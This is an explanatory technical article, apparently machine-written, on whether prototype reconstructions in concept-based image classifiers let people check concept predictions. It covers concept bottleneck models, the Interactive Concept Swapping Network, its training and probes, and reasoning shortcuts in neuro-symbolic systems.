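# Prototype reconstructions as a check on concept predictions: what people can catch and when the model should abstain

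## Concepts, prototypes and reconstructions

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as a species to a photograph of a bird or a severity grade to an X-ray. Some classifiers also predict concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "blue" or "triangle". A few do so by comparing the picture with prototypes, which are learned vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent a typical instance of something. These classifiers include a decoder, a network that turns the matched prototypes back into an image called a prototype reconstruction. A person can compare the reconstruction with the original picture to judge whether the predicted concepts look right. Whether this check is useful depends partly on the network and partly on the person.

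### Concepts first, label second

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual design for a classifier that works through concepts. One network predicts a list of concepts from the image, and another, usually much simpler, predicts the label from that list. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the label network receives no other information about the image. Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical findings as concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird collection, CUB, has since become the standard test for these models.

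Models that predict concepts first lose little accuracy. The best concept model for birds misidentified the species in 19.9% of test photographs, against 17.5% for a similar network without concept training, and got about 3% of the individual attributes wrong. On the X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

A person can correct individual concept predictions. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the scan can change that one entry and let the label network recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded true values. Correcting two findings lowered the root-mean-square error in severity from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The simulation had the true value of every concept, whereas a real user first has to notice that a concept is wrong.

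### What a concept's name leaves open

A concept also may not mean what its name suggests. The name comes from whoever labelled the training data, and training rewards the network for matching that label, whichever part of the image it uses. The network can therefore rely on any feature that reliably accompanies the concept. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector may then use the background as evidence for "wings" even when every concept label is correct. A feature that accompanies the concept in the training data without being part of it is called a confounder. Two concepts can also become indistinguishable to the network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) describes a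 hypothetical data set with cherries and no strawberries, where "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, so the network cannot learn the difference from the data.

High concept accuracy does not rule this out, because the test images usually contain the same confounders as the training images. Koh and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote.

Tests on bird models support this worry. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods might be ill-suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. Raman and colleagues tested the models more directly by blacking out parts of the photograph.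 In a standard bottleneck model, covering the body part that a concept refers to shifted the concept's score (from 0 to 1) by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part shifted it by 0.107. With the tail blacked out, the model still predicted the tail's colour, presumably from the head and body. The gap was wider on everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" or "spoon" (0.144 against 0.095), so the severity of the failure varies.

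The labels are part of the cause. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird attributes by majority vote, so every photograph of a species carries the same 112 labels, whether or not the tail, for example, is in view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-wide labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. They conclude that a model can score well above that level only by predicting attributes typical of the species, including ones that the photograph does not show. To see where the evidence came from, they trained a model in which each concept score depends on a single small patch of the image. With species-wide labels, the strongest patch lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts.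 The model was using the head, which is highly distinctive of the species, to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. With labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the named part in photographs given to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, so someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

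Some results suggest the opposite. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of place during training and shuffling the places at test time. The concept models got the species wrong 48–50% of the time, against 63% for the ordinary network, because several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against several backgrounds. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained bird models independently and swapped their concept detectors. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the detectors agreed on 95.7% of concept predictions. This is good evidence that the detectors are consistent, but not that they respond to the named body part, since detectors trained on the same species-wide labels can all learn the same shortcut.

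A user of a bottleneck model sees only a concept's name and a score. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept named "has stripes" may depend on background cues or stray textures, and that the user cannot check this directly. Their solution, like the older one described below, is to have the network produce an image of what it has matched.

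### Autoencoders

An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, can produce such an image. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) lists three parts: an encoder, a code (the "latent representation") and a decoder. The encoder f turns an image x into the code f(x), and the decoder g turns the code into an image g(f(x)), the reconstruction. If the code could hold everything in the image, the network could simply copy it, so the usual design forces the image through a small central layer. This limits the code to a short list of numbers, and training has to find a list that preserves what matters for rebuilding the training images. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) made this design workable for networks with many layers.

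The reconstruction error measures how much the copy differs from the original. The common version subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives ‖x − g(f(x))‖². Training makes this number small on the training images but not necessarily on other kinds of images, so a large error might be a sign that the input is unlike anything the network has learned from.

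### Classifying by distance to prototypes

In psychology, a prototype is an average representation built up over many examples of a concept, while an exemplar is a particular remembered example. Researchers still dispute how much each contributes to human concepts. Machine learning researchers use the term "prototype" loosely for a learned vector that represents a typical instance of a concept, an image part or a class.

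*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) combines prototypes with an autoencoder. The network encodes the input and computes the squared distance from the code f(x) to each of m prototypes p₁, …, pₘ. For each class, it takes a weighted sum of these distances, then converts the sums into probabilities. The weight between a prototype and the class it resembles is usually strongly negative, so a large distance from a prototype "6" lowers the score for class 6, while a small distance barely changes it. Because prototypes have the same format as codes, the decoder can also turn a prototype into an image that a person can look at.

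Training minimises a sum of four terms, L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂, in which the λs set the relative weights and n is the number of training images:

- E is the classification error (cross-entropy), which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.
- R = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² is the average reconstruction error.
- R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖² pulls every prototype towards the code of at least one training image.
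- R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖² pulls the code of every training image towards at least one prototype.

R₁ and R₂ are included to help the human reader. Li and colleagues tried leaving them out when the task was to name the viewing angle of cars in computer-generated pictures. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images, and without R₂, some were near-duplicates that failed to cover the data.

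On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network compressed each image of 784 pixels into a code of 40 numbers and learned 15 prototypes. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.24% for a version without the prototype layer and 99.23% for a plain convolutional network, so the prototypes barely affected accuracy on this easy task. The average reconstruction error on the training set was 4.22, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most decoded prototypes looked like clean handwritten digits. For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three that looked like a 6, and the network gave that class a probability of 99.99%.

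The exception among the 15 prototypes had a decoded image that looked like a 2, but its weights tied it more strongly to 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than to 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that hiding the tail of that 2 makes it resemble a 7 and joining two of its ends makes it resemble an 8. Still, a person who saw only the image would have misjudged the prototype's role in the network.

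The design has a more basic limitation for checking concepts, which is that each prototype stands for a whole input. A decoded 6 lets a person question the label "6", but no prototype corresponds to "has a loop" or "leans to the right". Colamonaco and colleagues also point out that this network's prototypes depict entire images and that it uses no concepts. The number of whole-image prototypes needed also grows quickly. Simple shapes in four forms, four colours and two sizes require 32, one for each combination, whereas ten prototypes would be enough if each stood for a single concept.

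### The 2022 proposal and what it might catch

Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, a paper for the 2022 computer-vision conference CVPR, moved from whole images to separate concepts. Their Interactive Concept Swapping Network keeps a set of prototypes for each concept category (a group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as colour) and decodes the matched prototypes together into one picture. Most work with such autoencoders does not use the decoder after training, but Stammer and colleagues suggested keeping it for two purposes.

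A person can inspect the prototype reconstruction of a new input to "confirm whether the predicted concepts make sense" and "possibly detect undesired model behavior". A threshold on the reconstruction error would also give a rough, heuristic indication of how certain the network is about the concepts in an input it has not seen before. Both suggestions take up a few lines in a paper mainly about learning and revising concepts. The experiments used simulated rather than recruited users and did not measure how well any particular threshold worked.

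Those few lines run together three kinds of trouble, and success against one says little about the others.

When the network makes a wrong prediction on a single image, a person can reject it just by comparing the input with the reconstruction, provided the difference is visible and the person looks for it. For example, if the input shows a blue triangle and the network predicts "blue" and "circle", the decoder draws a blue circle.

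Unwanted model behaviour is a systematic fault, in which the network applies a wrong rule to many images. Suppose every triangle in the training data happened to be blue, and the network learned to predict "triangle" from the colour. For each blue triangle, the prediction is correct and the reconstruction matches, so a person checking them has nothing to notice. The fault shows only when the network is given a blue circle or a red triangle. Even then, the person sees one odd result and would probably need several more to work out the rule behind it.

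An unfamiliar input differs from anything in the training data. For example, a network trained only on circles, triangles, squares and pentagons will match a half-circle to one of those shapes, even though none is correct. A person might notice the mismatch in the picture. The error threshold is meant to detect it automatically, so that the network can abstain by withholding its prediction and leaving the case to a person.

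## How a concept swapping network produces its picture

Stammer and colleagues' Interactive Concept Swapping Network is an autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into numbers that can take any value, but this network reduces it to one slot from a short list in each concept category, for example one shape, one colour and one size. Its decoder redraws the image from those slots alone. The "concept subspace network" in Tucker and Shah's *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness* (2022) is a different model with the same abbreviation, CSN.

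### Matching an image to prototype slots

The image x first passes through an encoder, a convolutional network that turns it into a vector z of 512 numbers. This vector does not yet separate colour from shape, so a read-out encoder for each concept category extracts the information about that category. Each read-out encoder applies a single linear layer and then a simple nonlinear function to z, which gives a vector φ of 128 numbers. The main experiments used three categories, so every image yields three such vectors.

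Each category also has its own set of prototype slots, called a codebook. Each slot holds a prototype p, again a vector of 128 numbers, which training adjusts. Stammer and colleagues gave every category six slots and filled them with random numbers between −1 and 1, so no slot stands for anything at first. The network never receives the word "blue" either, so if the fourth colour slot ends up matching blue images, a person has to discover this by looking.

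Two steps turn a read-out vector into a choice of slot. The first compares φ with each of the six prototypes in its category using the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors point in similar directions. A softmax then converts the six scores into similarities that are positive and add up to 1:

s_k = exp(a_k) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

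Here a_k is the score for slot k, and the sum runs over the slots of that category. The second step applies another softmax to the similarities, this time with a temperature τ:

Π_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ)

The temperature controls how decisive the result is. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a category has three slots with similarities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 0.1 the exponents are 5, 3 and 2, which gives exp(5) ≈ 148.4, exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Dividing each by their sum, 175.9, gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following values:

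| Temperature τ | Slot with similarity 0.5 | Slot with similarity 0.3 | Slot with similarity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 0 | almost exactly 0 |

Stammer and colleagues trained the network for 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They started at a temperature of τ = 2 and lowered it every 1,000 epochs, through 0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 to 0.00001.

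At the highest temperature, τ = 2, the code stays spread across the slots even when the network's output matches one perfectly. With six slots, a similarity of 1 for one slot and 0 for the rest gives the matching slot an entry of only about 0.25, against 0.17 for an even split. The largest possible entry is about 0.60 at τ = 0.5 and comes close to 1 only at τ = 0.1. Early in training, when the temperature is high, the code therefore behaves like an ordinary list of continuous numbers, and the decoder can use small differences between them.

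Training starts with a high temperature because neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce the error, so a small change in a prototype must affect the output. The slope of Π_k with respect to s_k is Π_k(1 − Π_k)/τ, which is practically zero once Π_k has settled at 0 or 1. A network that made hard choices from the first epoch would therefore get almost no signal about which way to move its prototypes. Lowering the temperature gradually allows the prototypes to reach useful positions first, then removes the in-between values so that the decoder has to rely on which slot is on.

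The drawback is that the finished code does not record how close the choice was. The ratio between two slots' entries is exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ), so it depends on the gap between their similarities relative to the temperature. At τ = 0.00001, a gap of 0.0001 produces a ratio of exp(10), or about 22,000 to one. An image only slightly more similar to "circle" than to "pentagon" therefore gets almost the same shape code as an unmistakable circle. The similarities from the first softmax still differ between those two images, but the decoder does not receive them.

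### From the code to the picture

The network joins the entries of the three categories into one list of 18 numbers, the concept code y. After training, y effectively contains three ones and fifteen zeros. The decoder g turns y into the prototype reconstruction x̂ = g(y).

Each of the three categories offers six choices, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible hard codes. The decoder adds no randomness, so a trained network can draw at most 216 different pictures, however many different images it receives. The code doesn't record properties that none of the categories cover, such as surface texture, so the decoder can only fill in whatever was usual in training.

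The picture is also less directly connected to the prototypes than the name "prototype reconstruction" suggests. The decoder in the earlier network by Li and colleagues receives the prototype vector itself, but the swapping network's decoder is told only which slots are on, such as the fourth colour slot. The prototype in that slot determines which images match it, while the decoder learns separately what images with that slot on tend to look like. Training links the two, but a person looking at the reconstruction sees what the decoder has learned.

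When many training images share one code, the decoder has to produce the same picture for all of them. The picture with the smallest total squared error is their pixel-by-pixel average. For example, if three blue squares have values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the blue colour channel, the average is 0.8. Real decoders only approximate this average, but it is a useful guide to what a reconstruction contains. A slot that matches many shades of blue produces a middling blue, and one that matches two different shapes should produce something between them, weighted towards the more common shape.

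The averaging also leaves some reconstruction error even when every concept is predicted correctly, so a method that uses the error as a sign of unfamiliarity would have to allow for this.

### Why the network swaps codes

Nothing described so far makes the colour slots represent colour. If training only minimised reconstruction error on single images, the network could use its 216 codes in any way that kept the pictures close to the originals. One slot in the first category might stand for "large and blue" and another for "small or red". The reconstructions would be just as accurate, but a person could not make sense of the slots.

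To prevent this, Stammer and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images that have something in common. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, call this match pairing. The training data specify which factors the two images share, such as colour, but not the shared value. Shu and colleagues argue that such pairs can be easier to collect than labels. For example, it is simpler to photograph different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.

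Take a large blue triangle x and a small blue circle x′, a pair that shares colour. The network computes a code for each, and then exchanges the colour parts. The triangle keeps its own shape and size entries but gets the colour entries computed from the circle, and vice versa. The decoder draws both images from these mixed codes, and training reduces the pixel error of both drawings together:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖², averaged over the training pairs.

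If the colour slots contain only colour, the swap does no harm, because both images have the same colour slot on. If the network instead used one colour slot for "blue triangle" and another for "blue circle", the triangle's code would contain the "blue circle" slot after the swap, and the decoder would have conflicting information about what to draw. The network can reduce the resulting error by keeping shape out of the colour slots. The swap therefore encourages separate concepts without an additional loss term, whereas Li and colleagues needed a four-part loss for their prototypes.

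Each swap tests only one category, though. In the example, the triangle keeps its own shape entries, so a shape slot that stood for "blue triangle" would cause no extra error. That fault would cause extra error only with a pair such as a blue triangle and a red triangle, where the images exchange shape entries and one of them would come out in the wrong colour. For each category, training therefore needs pairs that match in that category and differ in the others.

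Shu and colleagues define disentanglement exactly, and their definitions are easiest to state for the decoder. The colour slots are consistent if fixing them fixes the drawn colour, whatever happens to the other slots. They are restricted to colour if changing only them changes only the drawn colour. When both hold, the slots disentangle colour from everything else. Neither property implies the other for a single category. But consistency in every category is enough for full disentanglement, because a change to the shape slots that also altered the colour would violate the consistency of the colour slots.

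Pairs can be useful without isolating one category. Shu and colleagues prove that if a representation is consistent for shape and colour together, and for colour and size together, it is also consistent for colour alone, because colour is the category the two combinations share.

These proofs concern generative models that learn the full distribution of the image pairs. The swapping network minimises pixel error instead, and any training run may stop at an imperfect solution. Swapping therefore does not guarantee that the slots separate the concepts cleanly, and in some experimental runs they did not.

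How much the pairs help also depends on what they share. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) trained a different type of autoencoder on image pairs. It performed best when the two images differed in a single factor, and worse as they had less in common. This suggests that loosely matched pairs would also train the swapping network less well, although nobody has shown this.

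Someone still has to know which categories exist and which of them each pair shares. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) presents a later system from Stammer's group that learns from unlabelled images. The paper says this kind of supervision needs prior knowledge of the subject.

### The data set and the probe scores

Stammer and colleagues built a data set called Elementary Concept Reasoning for their experiments. It consists of computer-generated images of geometric objects in four shapes (circle, triangle, square and pentagon), two sizes and four colours. They varied the exact shade of each colour at random, so the network has to group a range of pixel values as "blue", for example.

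A network that used one slot for each of these concepts would need ten of its 18 slots, leaving two spare in shape, two in colour and four in size. Spare slots are useful if someone wants to add a concept later, but they also let the network split one concept between two slots.

Stammer and colleagues used probes to test whether the codes captured the concepts. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the true shape, colour and size from the finished code. If a simple classifier succeeds, the code must contain the information in an accessible form. One probe was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual entries, and the other was logistic regression, which computes weighted sums of the entries.

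The decision tree reached 99.92% accuracy and logistic regression 99.87%. A clean code makes this easy because a tree can determine the shape by testing at most three slots, the colour by testing three more and the size by testing one. That makes seven tests in all, which fits within the depth of eight that Stammer and colleagues allowed their trees.

They ran the same probes on four baselines, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of autoencoder with some controlled randomness in its code:

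- a VAE with the standard kind of continuous code
- β-VAE, whose training puts more weight on keeping the code simple
- Cat-VAE, whose code consists of choices between categories, here three variables with six options each
- Ada-VAE, the pair-trained type that Locatello and colleagues introduced

The swapping network outperformed these baselines, but the comparison was uneven. Each baseline had three latent variables, so for the continuous models the probe had to work from three numbers instead of 18 separate entries. A logistic regression can easily identify four shapes from four on–off entries, but it can identify them from a single continuous number only if the shapes fall in separate ranges. Cat-VAE had the most similar code format and is the fairest comparison in that respect. The baselines also trained for 2,000 epochs, a quarter as long as the swapping network, and it is unclear whether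 longer training would have helped them.

More importantly for anyone using the picture, a probe score doesn't evaluate it, because the probe's input is the code and not what the decoder draws from it. The probe also uses the true labels to learn which slots match which concept names. If the network had split "blue" between two slots, the probe would learn that both mean blue and score just as well, while a person going through the slots would find a duplicate. The 99.92% score shows that a simple mapping from codes to concepts exists and can be learned from labels, but a person who has only the reconstruction must work out that mapping by eye.

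### Two shapes in one slot

Stammer and colleagues inspected the codes of the trained networks and found that pentagons and circles shared a shape slot in two of the training runs, even though two shape slots were spare. The confusion is understandable because a pentagon covers much the same pixels as a circle of similar size, so drawing one in place of the other adds little pixel error.

Looking at the slots revealed a fault that the probe scores hardly reflected. If the codes for pentagons and circles had been identical throughout a run, a probe could only have guessed between them, and with equally common shapes it would have got the shape wrong in about a quarter of that run's images. The average accuracy was above 99.8%, so either the overlap affected few images or some other entry in the code still distinguished the two shapes.

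Stammer and colleagues then repaired the networks by adding a term to the loss, meant to imitate user feedback. A user can either reject a slot or choose a set of images and name the slot they should have. For a rejected slot, the added term is the mean squared difference between that slot's entry and 0, so further training drives the network away from using it. For an assigned slot, the term is the mean squared difference between that slot's entry and 1, calculated over the chosen images. To fix the shared slot, the user selects images of pentagons and assigns them a slot of their own.

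They also raised the temperature from 0.00001 back to 0.0001 so that the network could change. The slope formula given earlier suggests that the correction would have had very little effect at the lowest temperature, where nearly every entry sits at 0 or 1 and the slope is almost zero. At ten times that temperature, a wider range of near-ties can still shift.

After the revision, both probes reached 100%. Stammer and colleagues used the same procedure to teach a network a new concept. These results are encouraging because they show that the network can learn a correction to one slot without ruining the others, at least on simple images.

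The experiments involved no real user. Stammer and colleagues selected the images for the feedback by their true labels, so the simulated user picked out exactly the right pentagons every time. A real user could overlook the shared slot, choose the wrong images or correct a slot that was fine. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) classes the network among methods that rely on human interaction, which fairly describes the design's purpose but not how the experiments worked.

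### Looking at the picture at test time

A new image has no partner, so the network does no swap. The encoder and read-out encoders produce the three vectors, the two softmax steps select a slot in each category, and the decoder draws a picture from the resulting code. The user gets three slot numbers and a picture to compare with the original. A visible difference between the picture and the original can mean that a prediction is wrong, or that a slot means something other than the user thought.

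A user can also skip the input image and write a code by hand to find out what a slot stands for. The decoder always needs the whole code, so it cannot produce a picture of "blue" alone. Switching on the blue slot and leaving the shape and size entries at zero would give the decoder a kind of code that never appeared in training, and the output could be anything. To look at the colour slots, the user has to fix a shape and a size, such as a large square, and then step through the six colours. The models that Colamonaco and colleagues proposed later avoid this by decoding each prototype into its own image.

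Checking every slot this way takes 16 pictures: one starting picture, plus five alternatives in each of the three categories. This is manageable, but it shows each slot in only one setting. A colour slot might produce blue squares but greenish triangles, which would violate consistency in the sense of Shu and colleagues, and a user who saw only squares would miss it. Ruling this out completely would take all 216 pictures. Adding categories quickly makes that impractical, since five categories of six slots already allow 7,776 pictures.

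No participant in the 2022 experiments judged a reconstruction. Stammer and colleagues examined the codes themselves, knowing how the network worked and which ten concepts it was supposed to have learned. They found the shared slot, so informed developers can detect this kind of fault in a small network. The experiments didn't measure how often someone else would notice the same fault from pictures. Pentagons and circles are also hard to tell apart, both by eye and by pixel error. A decoder that averages the two would draw a pentagon with soft corners, which a user could easily mistake for ordinary blur.

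Stammer and colleagues did not choose a value for the proposed error threshold either, and a suitable value would depend on the data. Random variation in shade adds to the error of every correctly matched image, and it adds more for larger objects because it affects more pixels. A single threshold would treat large and small objects differently even in this data set of very simple images.

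## What the picture can reveal and what it can hide

A prototype reconstruction is a good check on a concept prediction only if a wrong prediction makes the picture look wrong. Some wrong predictions still produce a picture that matches the original perfectly. The picture also has to reflect what the network used to make its prediction. A good match doesn't guarantee this, because the decoder can draw a convincing triangle whether or not the network recognised the triangle by its outline.

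### Seven faults on coloured shapes

Suppose someone has trained a swapping network on the coloured shapes of Stammer and colleagues, looked through its slots and given each a name, such as "blue" for the fourth colour slot. For each new image, a user sees the original, the reconstruction, and the numbers and names of the matched slots. The table lists seven faults and what the user would see for each. The entries follow from how the network works and are not experimental results.

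| Fault | What the user sees | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A blue triangle gets the code for green | A green triangle next to the blue original | One picture |
| Two shapes share a slot | A blend of the two, or the more common one | One picture if the shapes are very different, otherwise several |
| Blue is spread over two slots | A good match every time | Several images, and attention to the slot numbers |
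| A slot has the wrong name | A good match with the wrong word beside it | One picture, if the user reads the name |
| A confounder always accompanies a shape | A good match as long as the two occur together | Several images, including some that separate the two |
| The image shows a half-circle, a shape missing from the training data | A familiar shape, such as a full circle | One picture |
| The concepts are correct but the label is wrong | A good match | The picture cannot help |

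The proposal works best for the blue triangle with a green code, because the decoder receives only the code and cannot copy the blue from the original. But Stammer and colleagues also describe an optional version of the network in which an extra read-out encoder passes continuous numbers straight to the decoder, to preserve information that a user may want to turn into concepts later. With those numbers, the decoder could draw a blue triangle even when the matched slot is "green", which would make the picture look more like the original but less useful as a check.

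When two shapes share a slot, the decoder tends to blend them. A blend of a triangle and a square looks odd in a single picture, but a blend of the pentagon and circle from the 2022 experiments is easy to miss. Training discourages the obvious mergers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that assigns the value 4 to both handwritten 2s and handwritten 5s. The decoder would have to turn the same value into two different digits, which raises the reconstruction error. The increase is larger when the two shapes differ in more pixels, so the mergers that remain after training will tend to be the ones that people also find hard to see.

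If a network spreads one colour over two slots, with light blues in one and dark blues in the other, each reconstruction is closer in shade to its original than a single average blue would be. A user who judged by resemblance alone would therefore prefer the faulty network. The fault matters once somebody attaches a rule to one of the slots, because the rule then misses many blue objects. To find the fault, the user has to notice that similar objects keep getting different slots, or look through the slots and see that two of them are blue.

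A wrong name has no effect on either image. If the person who named the slots wrote "green" for the blue one, the reconstruction of a blue triangle still shows a blue triangle. An interface that showed the two images without the names would hide this fault.

When a confounder is present, a matching reconstruction is uninformative until the network is tested on inputs that contain either the confounder or the real feature, but not both. Suppose every triangle in the training data has a small white dot in the top left corner. No slot represents the dot, so the decoder draws it as part of every triangle, whether the network identifies triangles by their outline, by the dot or by both. A user who spots the dot in the reconstruction has a good reason to try triangles without one, but the dot alone doesn't show that the network relies on it.

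A half-circle reconstructed as a full circle is easy to notice. It is harder to tell whether the network has misread a familiar shape or has no slot for this one. The fixes differ, because a missing shape needs a new slot. Prototype networks can force even very strange images into their existing prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) gave photographs of birds to networks trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. The networks were supposed to abstain on such images, but they classed about 65% of the birds as familiar and never abstained.

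The picture is also unaffected by anything that happens after the code. If a label network receives "blue" and "triangle" and outputs the wrong class, the reconstruction is still a blue triangle. In the X-ray task of Koh and colleagues, a network could get every finding right and still give the wrong severity grade, so the radiologist would have to check the grade itself.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

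Conversely, a network can reach the right label through the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. They study it mostly in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network predicts concepts from the input and fixed rules written by people derive the label from those concepts. The training data usually contain the final labels but few or no concept labels, so training rewards any concepts that lead to the right label.

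Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" in both situations always stops correctly, so its task accuracy does not reveal the confusion. The same network is dangerous under a different rule, such as one that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is on the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the car drives on.

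Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, say that a network takes a reasoning shortcut if it gives the training labels the highest likelihood that any setting of its parameters could achieve, while its concept probabilities p(C | x) differ from the true ones, p*(G | x). Here x is the input, C stands for the predicted concepts and G for the true ones. In their example, a network learns to add two handwritten digits from training data that contain only the pairs 0 and 6 (sum 6) and 2 and 8 (sum 10). It can get every sum right while misreading every digit if it reads the first pair as 3 and 3 and the second as 5 and 5.

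The rule partly determines whether shortcuts exist. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of concepts, C₁ and C₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. Under the rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four possible labels comes from exactly one combination, so a network that gets every label right must also have the right concepts. Under the rule "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the label 1, so the network can confuse them and still get every label right. More varied training data can also remove shortcuts. In the addition example, adding a pair of 0s with the sum 0 and a pair of 2s with the sum 4 would be enough to determine all four digits, if the network reads both positions in the same way.

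Concept labels do not prevent the problem if training gives them too little weight. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained concept bottleneck models on their own images of coloured shapes, with ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes. With the concept labels at full weight, the predicted concepts agreed with the true ones 98.5% of the time. At a hundredth of that weight, agreement fell to 51.6%, about as good as guessing, yet the models still classified 99.6% of the images correctly. Each model's concept outputs had in effect become a code specific to that model. Connecting one model's concept detector to another's label network reduced classification accuracy to 20.5%, roughly chance for five classes.

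A reconstruction could expose some of these shortcuts. In the example with 2s and 5s, it would show a blend or the wrong digit. But it would not expose a clean swap, in which the network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The decoder learns to draw a 0 for the value called "1", and the reconstruction error is as low as if the names were right. This is the wrong-name fault from the table, but caused by training rather than by a careless user.

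Reconstruction has done less in practice than the theory suggests. Andolfi and Giunchiglia added a reconstruction loss to three neuro-symbolic systems that learn to add handwritten digits from a restricted set of pairs, a task called MNIST-EvenOdd. They scored the digit predictions with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The scores with the reconstruction loss were 0.07, 0.01 and 0.05, no real improvement on the 0.04 to 0.05 without it. The networks still merged digits, using only about three of the ten available values. It is unclear why the loss failed to prevent even these mergers. One possible reason is that the decoder received more than the concepts, as in the optional version of the swapping network.

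### Tying a concept to a labelled example

A few labelled examples helped much more. For MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia picked one image of each digit at random and labelled it. The prototype of a concept is the average of the vectors that the encoder produces for its labelled examples. The system then measures the squared distance between the vector z of a new image and each prototype p_c, and converts the distances into probabilities:

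p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − p_k‖²)

The sum runs over all the concepts in the category. Training adjusts the encoder to classify any spare labelled examples correctly and to make predictions for the unlabelled images that satisfy the rules.

When a prediction breaks a rule, training can normally restore the rule by changing any of the outputs, but with prototypes the correction also depends on how close the image already is to each prototype. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a dog photograph that lies near the "dog" prototype and far from the "shark" prototype. The error signals for dog, cat, duck and shark have magnitudes of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, whereas in an ordinary network all four would be about 1.0. This makes it hard for training to satisfy the rule by changing the prediction from dog to shark.

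Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on real driving scenes and two artificial tasks, MNIST-EvenOdd and a puzzle with coloured shapes called Kand-Logic. The table gives the concept F1 scores for DeepProbLog, one of the three systems. In the middle column, the network had no prototypes but trained on the labelled examples beforehand. For the two artificial tasks, this training also included more than 150 altered copies of those examples.

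| Task | Standard system | With prior training on the labelled examples | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

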